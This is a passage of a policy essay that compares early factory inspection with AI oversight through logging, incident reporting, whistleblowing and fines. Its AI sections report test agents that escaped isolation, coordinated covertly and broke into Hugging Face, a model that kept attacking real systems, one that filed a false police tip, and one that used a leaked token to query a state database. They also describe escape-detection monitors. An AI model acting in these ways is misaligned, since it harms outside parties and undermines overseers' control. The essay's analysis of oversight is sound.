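Workers could correct a false register, but they had good reason to keep quiet. An owner could dismiss a worker who testified against him, and Martin writes that magistrates sometimes ignored blatant intimidation of witnesses who depended on the accused for their living. Spinners and parents also risked incriminating themselves, since the Act allowed both to be fined.

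The inspectors' power to imprison workers who refused to testify was harsh, but it may have protected some witnesses, who could tell their employer they had no choice.

Parliament also offered complainants money. Under Section 43, the inspector or magistrate who tried a case could choose to give the complainant half the fine, which came to 10 shillings for an ordinary minimum fine of £1 and £10 for the maximum of £20. Ten shillings was about two weeks' wages for a child working the full day. A worker who lost his job, and perhaps his children's jobs too, would have been much worse off.

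A worker also could not complain anonymously, because section 35 required the complainant to give the accused written notice. The inspectors could avoid exposing a worker by having a constable complain instead, as in the imagined visit to Bury, but only if somebody other than a worker had seen the offence.

The rest of the fine went to schools for factory children. Horner took great care over this money, and his grants included £50 for globes and £10 for music teaching.

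### What a useful log contains

A log is a record that software writes automatically as it runs. If the Leeds bank's log noted only that the system had answered a customer at 10.42, it would be about as useful as a mill register that marked a child present. To investigate a complaint about loan advice, an examiner would need much more:

| Item in the log | What the examiner could find out |
|---|---|
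| The time, and a code for the customer | When the advice was given, and what else this customer asked |
| The versions of the model, instructions and filters | Whether the system had changed since the audit |
| The customer's message and any records the system looked up | Which facts the system had in front of it |
| Each action the system took, and any reply a filter blocked | Whether the model or the filter prevented a bad answer |
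| The final reply | What the customer actually read |
| Who reviewed the reply, and for how long | Whether the review could have been more than a formality |

With an entry this complete, the examiner can rerun the same conversation with one detail changed, such as the surname, whereas a factory inspector could not rerun a day at the mill with the overseer away. Anthropic ran a similar experiment after its models attacked real computer systems during security tests. It edited the transcript of one incident to make it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked.

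EU law is less specific about what to record. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks, notice substantial changes and monitor how the systems are working. It specifies the minimum contents of logs only for certain systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

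Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer each to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. These duties, like the others postponed for high-risk systems, will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. Six months is enough for a customer who complains promptly, but a bias that shows up only across several thousand loans could take longer to find.

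Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe and Asia. None fully covers how to coordinate stopping a system, what evidence to preserve, and when the system may run again. Evidence is easy to lose when a system is stopped, because switching off a computer can erase its temporary memory.

### Who holds the log

The evidence of an incident may be split between two organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to Perez, the agents found a way to communicate and reached the internet, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion but did not know where it had come from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

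The initial account described a single system that had strayed while pursuing its goal in the test. Later reports, including one by the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research, replaced it with an account of multiple agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board they had set up themselves. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own records, so the full explanation depended on the records OpenAI had kept and was willing to share.

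The evidence about the bank's loan adviser is also split between two companies. The developer may have a record of each request to the model, but only the bank knows which customer sent it and what happened to the application. If both companies attach the same reference number to each request, an examiner can match their logs, much as an inspector could compare the mill's register with the school's.

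### Detecting a changed log

A company can make its log hard to alter by linking the entries. When the software writes an entry, it calculates a fingerprint from the text of that entry and the fingerprint of the one before:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the new entry, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and H is the calculation that produces the new fingerprint. If the bank later rewrites a reply from 3 March, the fingerprint of that entry changes, and so does every fingerprint after it.

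The bank could alter its log and recalculate all the fingerprints, so it also has to send the latest one to an outsider, such as a regulator, every night. An altered log would no longer match the fingerprints the regulator holds. The regulator does not need to see any customer's conversation, and nobody can recover the text from a fingerprint.

This method cannot detect an entry that was false from the start or a conversation that the bank never logged. Detecting either requires a record held by someone other than the bank. The bank's software could give each customer a receipt containing the fingerprint of the conversation, and a customer whose receipt did not appear in the log would have proof that something was missing. Hardware attestation could help show that the named model wrote the reply.

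### Customers' privacy

A mill register contained little private information apart from children's sickness, but a bank's log may include a divorce, an illness or a gambling debt that a customer mentioned when asking about a loan. A fuller log is more useful to an examiner but would do more damage if it leaked. Data protection law in Britain and the EU requires the bank to keep no more personal data than it needs, and for no longer than it needs it.

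The examiner could avoid reading every conversation by running her software on the bank's computers and taking away only totals, such as how often the system discouraged applicants in each group. If the totals looked wrong, she could read a sample of conversations with the names removed.

Names are harder for the inspector to do without when she is investigating bias based on them. The bank could replace each surname with a code for the group it suggests, but she would need to check some of the coding herself, since a careless or dishonest bank could hide the bias by putting people in the wrong groups. The bank should also log which conversations she opens, to give customers some protection against officials who read them out of curiosity.

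### A false tip to the police

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a real unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report on the incident. The company had told the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one of those pages had a police tip form.

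The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the site gave no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. The police say the company told them on 7 October, while Anthropic's report gives the 8th. Taking the earlier date, only nine of the 81 days of delay came after Anthropic found the tip. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

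Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in their website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded. Two organisations had therefore held records of the same event for more than two months, but the records were of no use because nobody had read them.

Once Anthropic looked, its records explained far more than the police's could. They included the model's instructions, which showed the gap that had let the model submit the form. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, but says further analysis may change its view of the cases in the report. People can still disagree about why a model did something even when they have a complete transcript.

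The report of 9 October covered other actions on real websites. Claude Mythos 5, for example, found an access token in a state agency's public dashboard and used it to search the agency's database without paying the usual fee. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact.

No company could have people read all its logs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes a search for models that had reached the open internet during tests. At a minute per transcript, reading them all would have taken about 4,500 people a full year. Software has to do most of the reading and pass anything suspicious to a person.

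Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes two such systems. One searches transcripts after the event for models that escaped their test environment. The other blocks escape attempts in real time, ends the task and alerts a human. Neither was designed for a case like the false tip, in which the model was supposed to be on the internet and was using an ordinary form.

Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the cases in the report in testing. That is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew those cases, and the next problem may look different. The company has also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident in its monitoring. Conrad Stosz of Transluce welcomed the voluntary disclosure but said it underscored the need for independent verification. Outsiders know about these incidents because Anthropic chose to publish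 them, and they cannot tell how many others a company has missed or kept to itself.

### When companies must report an incident

The 1833 Act did not require factory owners to report accidents. The 1844 Act gave them 24 hours to notify the local certifying surgeon if an injury kept someone from returning to work by nine the next morning. The test was simple, and an absence was hard to hide from the other workers.

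The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days for some of the most disruptive incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

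The false tip would probably not have counted under either law, since both mainly cover much graver harm. But it shows a weakness in the deadlines, which start when the company learns of the incident. Anthropic told the police nine days after finding the tip, within a 15-day limit. A company that rarely reads its logs could meet every deadline and still report incidents months after they happen, so the law should also set a time limit for reviewing logs.

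### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said it had dismissed them after an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

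The researchers deny any misconduct. Korbak says he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He says that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI models possible to monitor. The researchers' open letter says he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests.

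Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes a letter warning that communications about the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". If so, evaluators may learn less from OpenAI's staff even if the company was right about the three researchers. Mill hands could also be frightened into silence by what happened to someone else.

Records could settle part of the dispute. An independent person could read the company's policies and the messages to METR, and judge whether the researchers had shared something they should not have. But the messages would not show why OpenAI dismissed the researchers instead of warning them, or what managers had told them they could discuss. Somebody would have to question the people involved to find that out.

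A company could avoid some of this uncertainty by telling its staff in writing, before an outside evaluation begins, what they may share with the evaluator.

### What the law protects

The EU's whistleblower directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act, protects employees, contractors and former staff who report to their employer or to a public authority. If a company dismisses someone after such a report, it must prove that it had another reason. The 1831 rule on night work also put the burden of proof on the employer.

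SB 53 bars AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company. It covers only employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents. The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company. An older California law protects employees more generally when they report lawbreaking to the authorities.

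Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 would protect an employee of the Leeds bank who reasonably believed that its system was discriminating illegally and told the bank or the financial regulator. Unlike a mill hand in 1833, she would not have to warn her employer before going to the regulator.

These laws fit the OpenAI case poorly. METR is a private organisation, so talking to it is not the same as reporting to an authority, and Korbak says he was doing his ordinary work, not reporting a breach. As private evaluators take on more inspection work, staff who speak to them need similar protection.

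Neither the EU directive nor SB 53 offers whistleblowers a share of the fine. The US securities regulator does, paying 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. Such a sum could make up for a lost career, which 10 shillings could not, but it might also encourage weak complaints.

### What still needs a witness

An AI log can settle questions of a kind the factory inspectors could not, since they never had comparable evidence of how long Betty had worked. If the Leeds bank's log is complete and unaltered, an examiner can establish to the second when the system replied, exactly what it wrote, and which customer records it had consulted. She can compare thousands of replies without relying on customers' memories or asking employees to risk their jobs.

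The examiner still needs people to tell her about anything outside the log. An engineer may know that the company runs another version of the model on a server she has never heard of. A loan officer can explain that he spends forty seconds on each decision because his manager expects ninety an hour. Someone who was at the meeting can say whether the executives had read the test results before they approved a release, even if the minutes record that they had.

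Logs can also put these witnesses at risk. A company's computers may record which employee opened a document, copied it or wrote to the examiner, so her promise of anonymity means little if she contacts staff through the company's systems. In 1844 Parliament let inspectors question workers out of the overseer's hearing. An examiner at an AI company likewise needs a way to contact staff that leaves no trace in logs their employer can read.

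## Penalties, and whether inspection changed conduct

An employer who gains more from an offence than he loses in court has little reason to stop, even if a witness or a log can prove it. Most fines under the 1833 Act ran from £1 to £20, and Leonard Horner complained that magistrates were far too ready to reduce them.

### Prosecutions, convictions and fines

Cawood reports that when Horner began in Lancashire in 1836, he sent every manufacturer a circular, inspected 596 mills in five weeks and prosecuted 114 owners, almost one for every five mills. That is about twenty mills a day, so either the visits were very short or his superintendents, who could not enter the manufacturing rooms, made many of them.

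In June 1837 Horner prosecuted the Ashworths of Bolton, who had a reputation as good employers. He and Henry Ashworth belonged to the same statistical society, and Cawood thinks Horner wanted to show that his acquaintances were not exempt. Factory owners sat beside the four magistrates in court. The magistrates dismissed three charges on technical grounds, convicted on three others and imposed the minimum fine. Cawood concludes that paying fines cost less than obeying the law.

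Horner took the firm to court again in 1840 over a child under thirteen, and produced a letter in which Ashworth admitted the offence. The magistrates agreed that it had taken place but acquitted the firm because the offence had not been wilful or grossly negligent. They fined the child's father instead.

| Date | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 1837 | The Ashworths, Bolton | Three charges upheld and three dismissed; fines of £3, costs of £2 11s. |
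| May 1840 | The Ashworths again | Firm acquitted; father fined £1 and costs |
| 1849 | Seven prosecutions by Horner | Magistrates supported him in one |
| July–October 1862 | Six employers, in south Wales and Burnley | Five fined £1 to £3; the sixth paid only costs |
| 1894 | 3,220 cases by the whole inspectorate | 75 dismissed |

The 1862 cases come from a page of The National Archives' *Reports of Inspectors of Factories (1863)*. Together, the six employers paid £8 in fines and £11 8s. 3d. in costs. Five were each convicted on one charge, and their other charges were withdrawn once they had paid the costs. In Burnley, a charge was withdrawn because of "the state of trade", as the American Civil War had cut off much of Lancashire's cotton.

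According to the 1894 figures in Hansard, courts dismissed only about one case in forty. By then the law was clearer and covered far more workplaces, so the contrast with 1849 does not show that magistrates had become fairer. Many of Horner's cases in 1849 probably concerned relays, and until *Ryder v Mills* magistrates disagreed about whether relays were legal.

Until 1844, inspectors could try cases themselves, which gave them more freedom to be severe. In an 1836 report reproduced by The National Archives, an inspector recorded boys saying they had worked for two days and a night. He told one of the masters that he would punish the offence "with all the severity in my power". The Act capped the penalty at £20 a day for each kind of offence.

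Prosecution could harm an owner beyond the fine, because the inspectors' reports printed offenders' names and addresses, and newspapers across the country carried extracts. In 1855 manufacturers formed an association, with Henry Ashworth as president, and denounced Horner's prosecutions as "highly disgraceful". Later that year they unsuccessfully petitioned the Home Secretary to remove him. They are unlikely to have done this over a few £1 fines, but they were also angry about the cost of fencing their machinery.

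### Horner's preference for persuasion

Horner dealt with most offences out of court. Martin finds that Horner and the other inspectors followed "an informal principle of minimal prosecution". If a mill had not put up the required notices, or a child's certificate was doubtful, Horner usually talked to the owner and extracted a promise. He was more willing to prosecute over working hours, but normally only after persuasion had failed or an owner had broken his word.

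He had practical reasons for this. He had to go back to the same mills and needed their owners to talk to him. He also risked losing in court, because the law was full of gaps, some of which MPs had put there to please manufacturers. Martin thinks he would have prosecuted more often under a better-drafted law.

The 114 prosecutions of 1836 are compatible with frequent warnings, because an inspector can prosecute one owner in five and still let many others off with a warning. In a January 1839 report, available on The Peel Web, Horner wrote that owners had "fairly observed" the main rules "in the majority of instances", and that he had prosecuted in many others. He expected little further improvement until Parliament amended the law.

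### Manufacturers as magistrates

Horner singled out the magistrates of Bury, Rochdale and Huddersfield for abusing their power to reduce fines. In 1840 a Commons committee publicly criticised the Lancashire magistrates and proposed barring mill owners from hearing factory cases. Parliament barred them in 1844.

Manufacturers were a small minority of the magistrates in each county, but they dominated some of the local courts that heard factory cases. *Judicial impartiality and the use of criminal law against labour* (Godfrey, 1999) puts them at 12.5% of those eligible to sit in the West Riding of Yorkshire between 1840 and 1880, and less than 5% in Lancashire at mid-century. In Bradford and neighbouring East Morley, 80% of the magistrates owned mills. The 1844 rule must have disqualified most of them from factory cases, leaving their friends and colleagues to hear those cases.

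Godfrey studied cases in which workers were the accused. A committee of worsted manufacturers prosecuted people for taking home materials from work, and won 82.4% of its cases between 1844 and 1876. The conviction rate for simple theft in Bradford in the late 1860s was 64%. Many of the workers the committee prosecuted had the stolen yarn on them or hidden at home, so the evidence was unusually strong and the higher conviction rate does not necessarily show bias. The manufacturers' own inspectors also complained that magistrates obstructed them.

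### The historians' dispute

Historians disagree about what the prosecutions show. The sociologist W. G. Carson argued in *The Conventionalization of Early Factory Crime* (1979) that offences were so common among otherwise respectable owners that inspectors came to accept them as a normal part of running a mill. They prosecuted only owners who seemed to break the law on purpose, and the other offenders hardly counted as criminals.

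Peter Bartrip and Paul Fenn replied in 1980 that the inspectors were short of time and money. A prosecution could take days that an inspector might have spent visiting other mills, and he might lose the case, whereas a warning took a few minutes. On this view, an inspector could strongly disapprove of an offence and still decide that a warning was the best use of his time.

If the inspectors were short of resources, they should have prosecuted more once they had more staff, whereas extra staff should have made little difference if the inspectors had come to accept the offences. The 3,220 cases of 1894 fit the first explanation better, but the comparison is weak because the law had by then spread to so many new trades.

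In *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts, 1833–55* (1984), A. E. Peacock argued that the inspectors had done well in court, which challenged the usual view that magistrates were biased. Bartrip's reply, *Success or failure?* (1985), questioned whether prosecution had succeeded, while Nardinelli's, *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts* (1985), suggested an explanation for the success. Peacock answered both in *Factory Act Prosecutions: A Hidden Consensus?* (1985). In 1999, Godfrey still found no consensus on whether magistrates had been biased.

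A conviction rate cannot settle the matter, because inspectors chose which cases to bring. Suppose a cautious inspector prosecutes only the ten clearest offences in his district and wins nine cases, a conviction rate of 90%. A bolder inspector facing the same offences prosecutes fifty and wins thirty. His rate is only 60%, but he has won more than three times as many convictions. Biased magistrates could even have raised the conviction rate by discouraging inspectors from bringing cases they might lose.

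### Child labour before and after 1833

The inspectors' own figures suggest that the Act had a large and rapid effect. You and Tertzakian (2025), in *Child labour and industrialization*, quote them from earlier work by the economist Clark Nardinelli and set their own estimates for 1851 beside them:

| Year and source | Children under 13 in textiles | Share of textile workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 1835, inspectors' reports | 56,000 | 15.9% |
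| 1838, inspectors' reports | 33,000 | 7.9% |
| 1850, inspectors' reports | – | 6.8% |
| 1851, census corrected for cotton | 58,000 | – |
| 1851, census corrected for all textiles | 72,000 | – |

The 1835 figures are a fair baseline because, as Nardinelli explains in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980), the inspectors did not begin to enforce the Act until after that year's count. But he argues that child labour was already declining before 1833, because better machines needed fewer children and rising wages made families less dependent on their children's earnings. Steam power was part of this change. In 1835 the proportion of children was 50% to 200% higher in water-powered mills than in steam-powered ones.

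Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, also finds that the share of children in cotton mills fell significantly before the Act, but explains the decline differently. The first mills employed mostly children because adults who had never worked in a factory were not very productive there. As the industry grew, so did the supply of experienced adults.

These explanations fit the decades before 1833 better than the three years after 1835. In Manchester, where steam power was well established, children made up 11% of the workforce. Even if every mill in the country had caught up with Manchester by 1838, the national share would still have been well above 7.9%. Something faster than new machinery must have reduced it, and enforcement is the obvious candidate.

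But enforcement could lower the figures even if no children left the mills. Once the inspectors began prosecuting, an owner had a reason to report an eleven-year-old as thirteen, and the child's parents could often supply a false certificate. The figures therefore don't show how many children left the mills and how many were falsely recorded as older.

You and Tertzakian doubt that the fall was real. They matched children in the records of two cotton firms, Quarry Bank in Cheshire and the Strutts in Derbyshire, with the 1851 census, and found that the census had missed a third of the children. They corrected for this to get their totals of 58,000 and 72,000. Their separate estimate for cotton, based on the ratio of children to men at Quarry Bank, is 34,000 children, fairly close to the 30,000 from the first method.

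In the Strutts' own records, children's share of the workforce rose from 17.9% in 1838 to 22.0% in 1841, then fell to 11.5% in 1844. At Quarry Bank in 1851, children made up about 9%. Better machinery had removed them from some spinning rooms, but the mill still employed them to wind yarn, tend the carding engines and help the mule spinners.

This is good evidence that children remained important to the mills, but weaker evidence that the inspectors' figures were wrong. Both firms were unusually large, and You and Tertzakian themselves think that large firms could best afford the schooling and shift systems that child workers required. The census also counted textile workers outside the factories. The Strutts' figures start in 1838, so they cannot show whether child labour fell between 1835 and 1838, and they are of little use for the years before 1833.

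Even if the number of children did not fall, their hours probably did. Before the Act, children commonly worked as long as adults. The half-time system of 1844 let them start work at age eight instead of nine, but limited most of them to six and a half hours a day. If 56,000 children had worked twelve hours each in 1835, they would have worked 672,000 hours a day in total. At six and a half hours each, 58,000 children would have worked 44% fewer hours (377,000), and 72,000 children would have worked 30% fewer. These sums assume that owners kept to the half-time rule. Because the law mostly limited hours, the number of children employed is a poor measure of its effect.

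### Did the Act favour large mills?

Howard Marvel's *Factory Regulation* (1977) suggests that the Act helped the owners of large steam-powered mills at the expense of those who relied on water. Large steam mills could run the same hours all year, while a mill on a small river might stop in a dry summer and need long days later to catch up. Water-powered mills also employed more children. For both reasons, the limit on children's hours did them more damage.

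The proposal for inspectors came mainly from manufacturers who wanted their rivals held to the same hours, which fits Marvel's argument. But an owner who already kept shorter hours could want this simply to avoid losing business to rivals who kept longer ones. Quarry Bank also complicates the division into large steam mills and small water mills, since it was one of the largest cotton firms in Britain and had a 100-horsepower waterwheel.

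If Marvel is right, the law's popularity with large firms is weak evidence about whether it protected children. It may still have protected them, since a rule can both help children and raise employers' profits.

### Senior's last hour

In 1837 the economist Nassau Senior attacked the Factory Act in published letters. He argued that a cotton mill made its entire profit in the last hour of the day, so that cutting an hour would ruin the mill.

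Senior imagined a manufacturer with £100,000 of capital: £80,000 in his building and machinery and £20,000 in raw cotton and wages. The mill sold £115,000 of goods a year and ran for eleven and a half hours a day, the average under the legal limit of 69 hours a week. Each of the 23 half-hours in the day therefore produced £5,000 of goods a year. Senior reckoned that the first twenty replaced the £100,000 of capital, the next paid for wear and tear, and only the last two produced the net profit of £10,000.

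The sum is wrong because the owner does not have to replace his whole mill every year, and because a mill that runs for less time uses less cotton. Suppose instead that the £115,000 of sales covers £60,000 of cotton, £30,000 of wages and £15,000 of fixed costs, leaving the same £10,000 of profit. If the mill runs an hour less, sales fall to £105,000 and the cotton bill to about £54,800. The owner would still make a profit of about £7,800 if wages fell in proportion to output, or about £5,200 if he paid the same wages as before.

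Horner relied less on arithmetic in his published reply. He argued that children were not free agents and needed the state's protection. He also argued that healthier and better-educated workers would attend more regularly, take more care of the machines and be less likely to strike. He said the best employers already knew this, and the law was for those who "care not a straw for the children". He found it hard to believe that profits were so precarious in a trade where people made enormous fortunes so quickly.

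In 1837 Horner still agreed with Senior that stopping mills from running their machinery for twelve hours a day would be disastrous, and he opposed interfering with adults' work. He had changed his mind by the early 1840s.

The Ten Hours Act of 1847 and the law of 1850 tested Senior's prediction. The first cut the legal week for women and young people to 58 hours, and the second raised it to 60. That was nine hours less than in his example, or an average of an hour and a half less a day. By his arithmetic, a mill that closed when these workers went home would lose £15,000 a year, its entire profit plus the money for wear and tear.

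The industry survived the factory laws, although Senior had predicted ruin. According to Cawood, Senior had given up his strict views by 1847. Martin writes that the laws did not ruin the British economy, and that in the 1860s some lace and hosiery manufacturers asked Parliament to include their trades, as the only way to guarantee fair competition. Faster machines and growing markets may have made up for the lost hours, so nobody can say whether profits would have been higher without the law.

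### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, an early test of compulsory AI audits, relies mainly on complaints for enforcement. Since July 2023, employers have been allowed to use certain automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias by race and sex within the previous year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

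The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 24 divided by 30, or 0.8. American discrimination cases often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 does not set a minimum, so an employer can comply with it by publishing a bad result, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

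*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided that the law does not apply, or uses no such tool.

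Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may really have been that fair, or employers with worse results may then have decided that the law did not cover them and did not publish their audits.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law. The responsible department had received two complaints in two years. When the auditors rang the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

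A better helpline would solve only part of the problem, because a rejected applicant may not know that software ranked her. Complaints work better when an inspector can follow them up on the spot. In 1849 a sub-inspector found nothing wrong at a mill in Earby, Yorkshire, until an anonymous tip from the workers led him to under-age children hidden in the latrines.

The narrow scope, the small fines, the shortage of complaints and the department's superficial checks could each explain why so few New York employers published audits, and the city's experience does not show which mattered most. A city that sent inspectors to employers under the same law would be a useful comparison.

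### Maximum fines in the EU

The EU AI Act allows much larger fines. The maximum in each case below is the higher of the two amounts, except that smaller companies face the lower amount for the first three kinds of breach.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using AI in a way the Act prohibits | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaking most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
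| Giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Breaking the rules for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |

Stan notes that a developer of a general-purpose model can incur a fine just by refusing a request for information.

No one appears to have been fined under the EU AI Act by early December 2026. The Commission had been able to fine developers for only four months, and it must give a developer time to answer its preliminary findings before fining it. The postponed duties for high-risk systems cannot lead to fines until they take effect, in December 2027 at the earliest. For now, a company cannot tell from the maximum fines how much it should expect to lose.

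### When a breach pays

An employer who cares only about money will break a rule if

*g* > *p* × *F*

where *g* is the gain from the breach, *F* is the fine and *p* is the chance of having to pay it.

If the owner of the mill in the corrected version of Senior's example illegally ran it for an extra half-hour a day, he would gain about £1,090 a year after paying for cotton and wages, or £3 10s. for each working day. A fine of £3, like the Ashworths', would be less than one day's gain. Even at the maximum fine of £20, the breach would stay profitable unless a court convicted him for about one day in every six, far more often than an inspector with 750 mills could manage.

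Yet Horner thought most owners obeyed the main rules. Fines alone are unlikely to explain this. Some owners may have feared for their reputations, some did not want to work children longer, and others may have obeyed because an inspector they respected asked them to. The surviving figures do not separate these motives, so they cannot show how much compliance would have risen with heavier fines.

In New York, the fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day's use of an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation, so the total could reach $20,000 on the fourteenth day. If an audit cost $20,000, an employer that expected to pay $500 once would save money by skipping it, but the daily fines are large enough to deter that employer if the department finds the breach and counts the days. With two complaints in two years, few employers had reason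 to expect the department to do so.

The European fines are large enough to matter even if the chance of paying one is small. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could save €10 million by skipping the safety tests that the law requires. The maximum fine would be €600 million, so the developer would lose money on average by skipping the tests if the chance of that fine were more than 1 in 60.

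If skipping the tests also lets the developer release its model three months before a rival and earn an extra €500 million, the chance of the maximum fine would have to be at least five in six to deter the developer. The Commission's power to keep the model off the market may then be a better deterrent than the fine, because the developer would lose the early sales it had broken the law to get.
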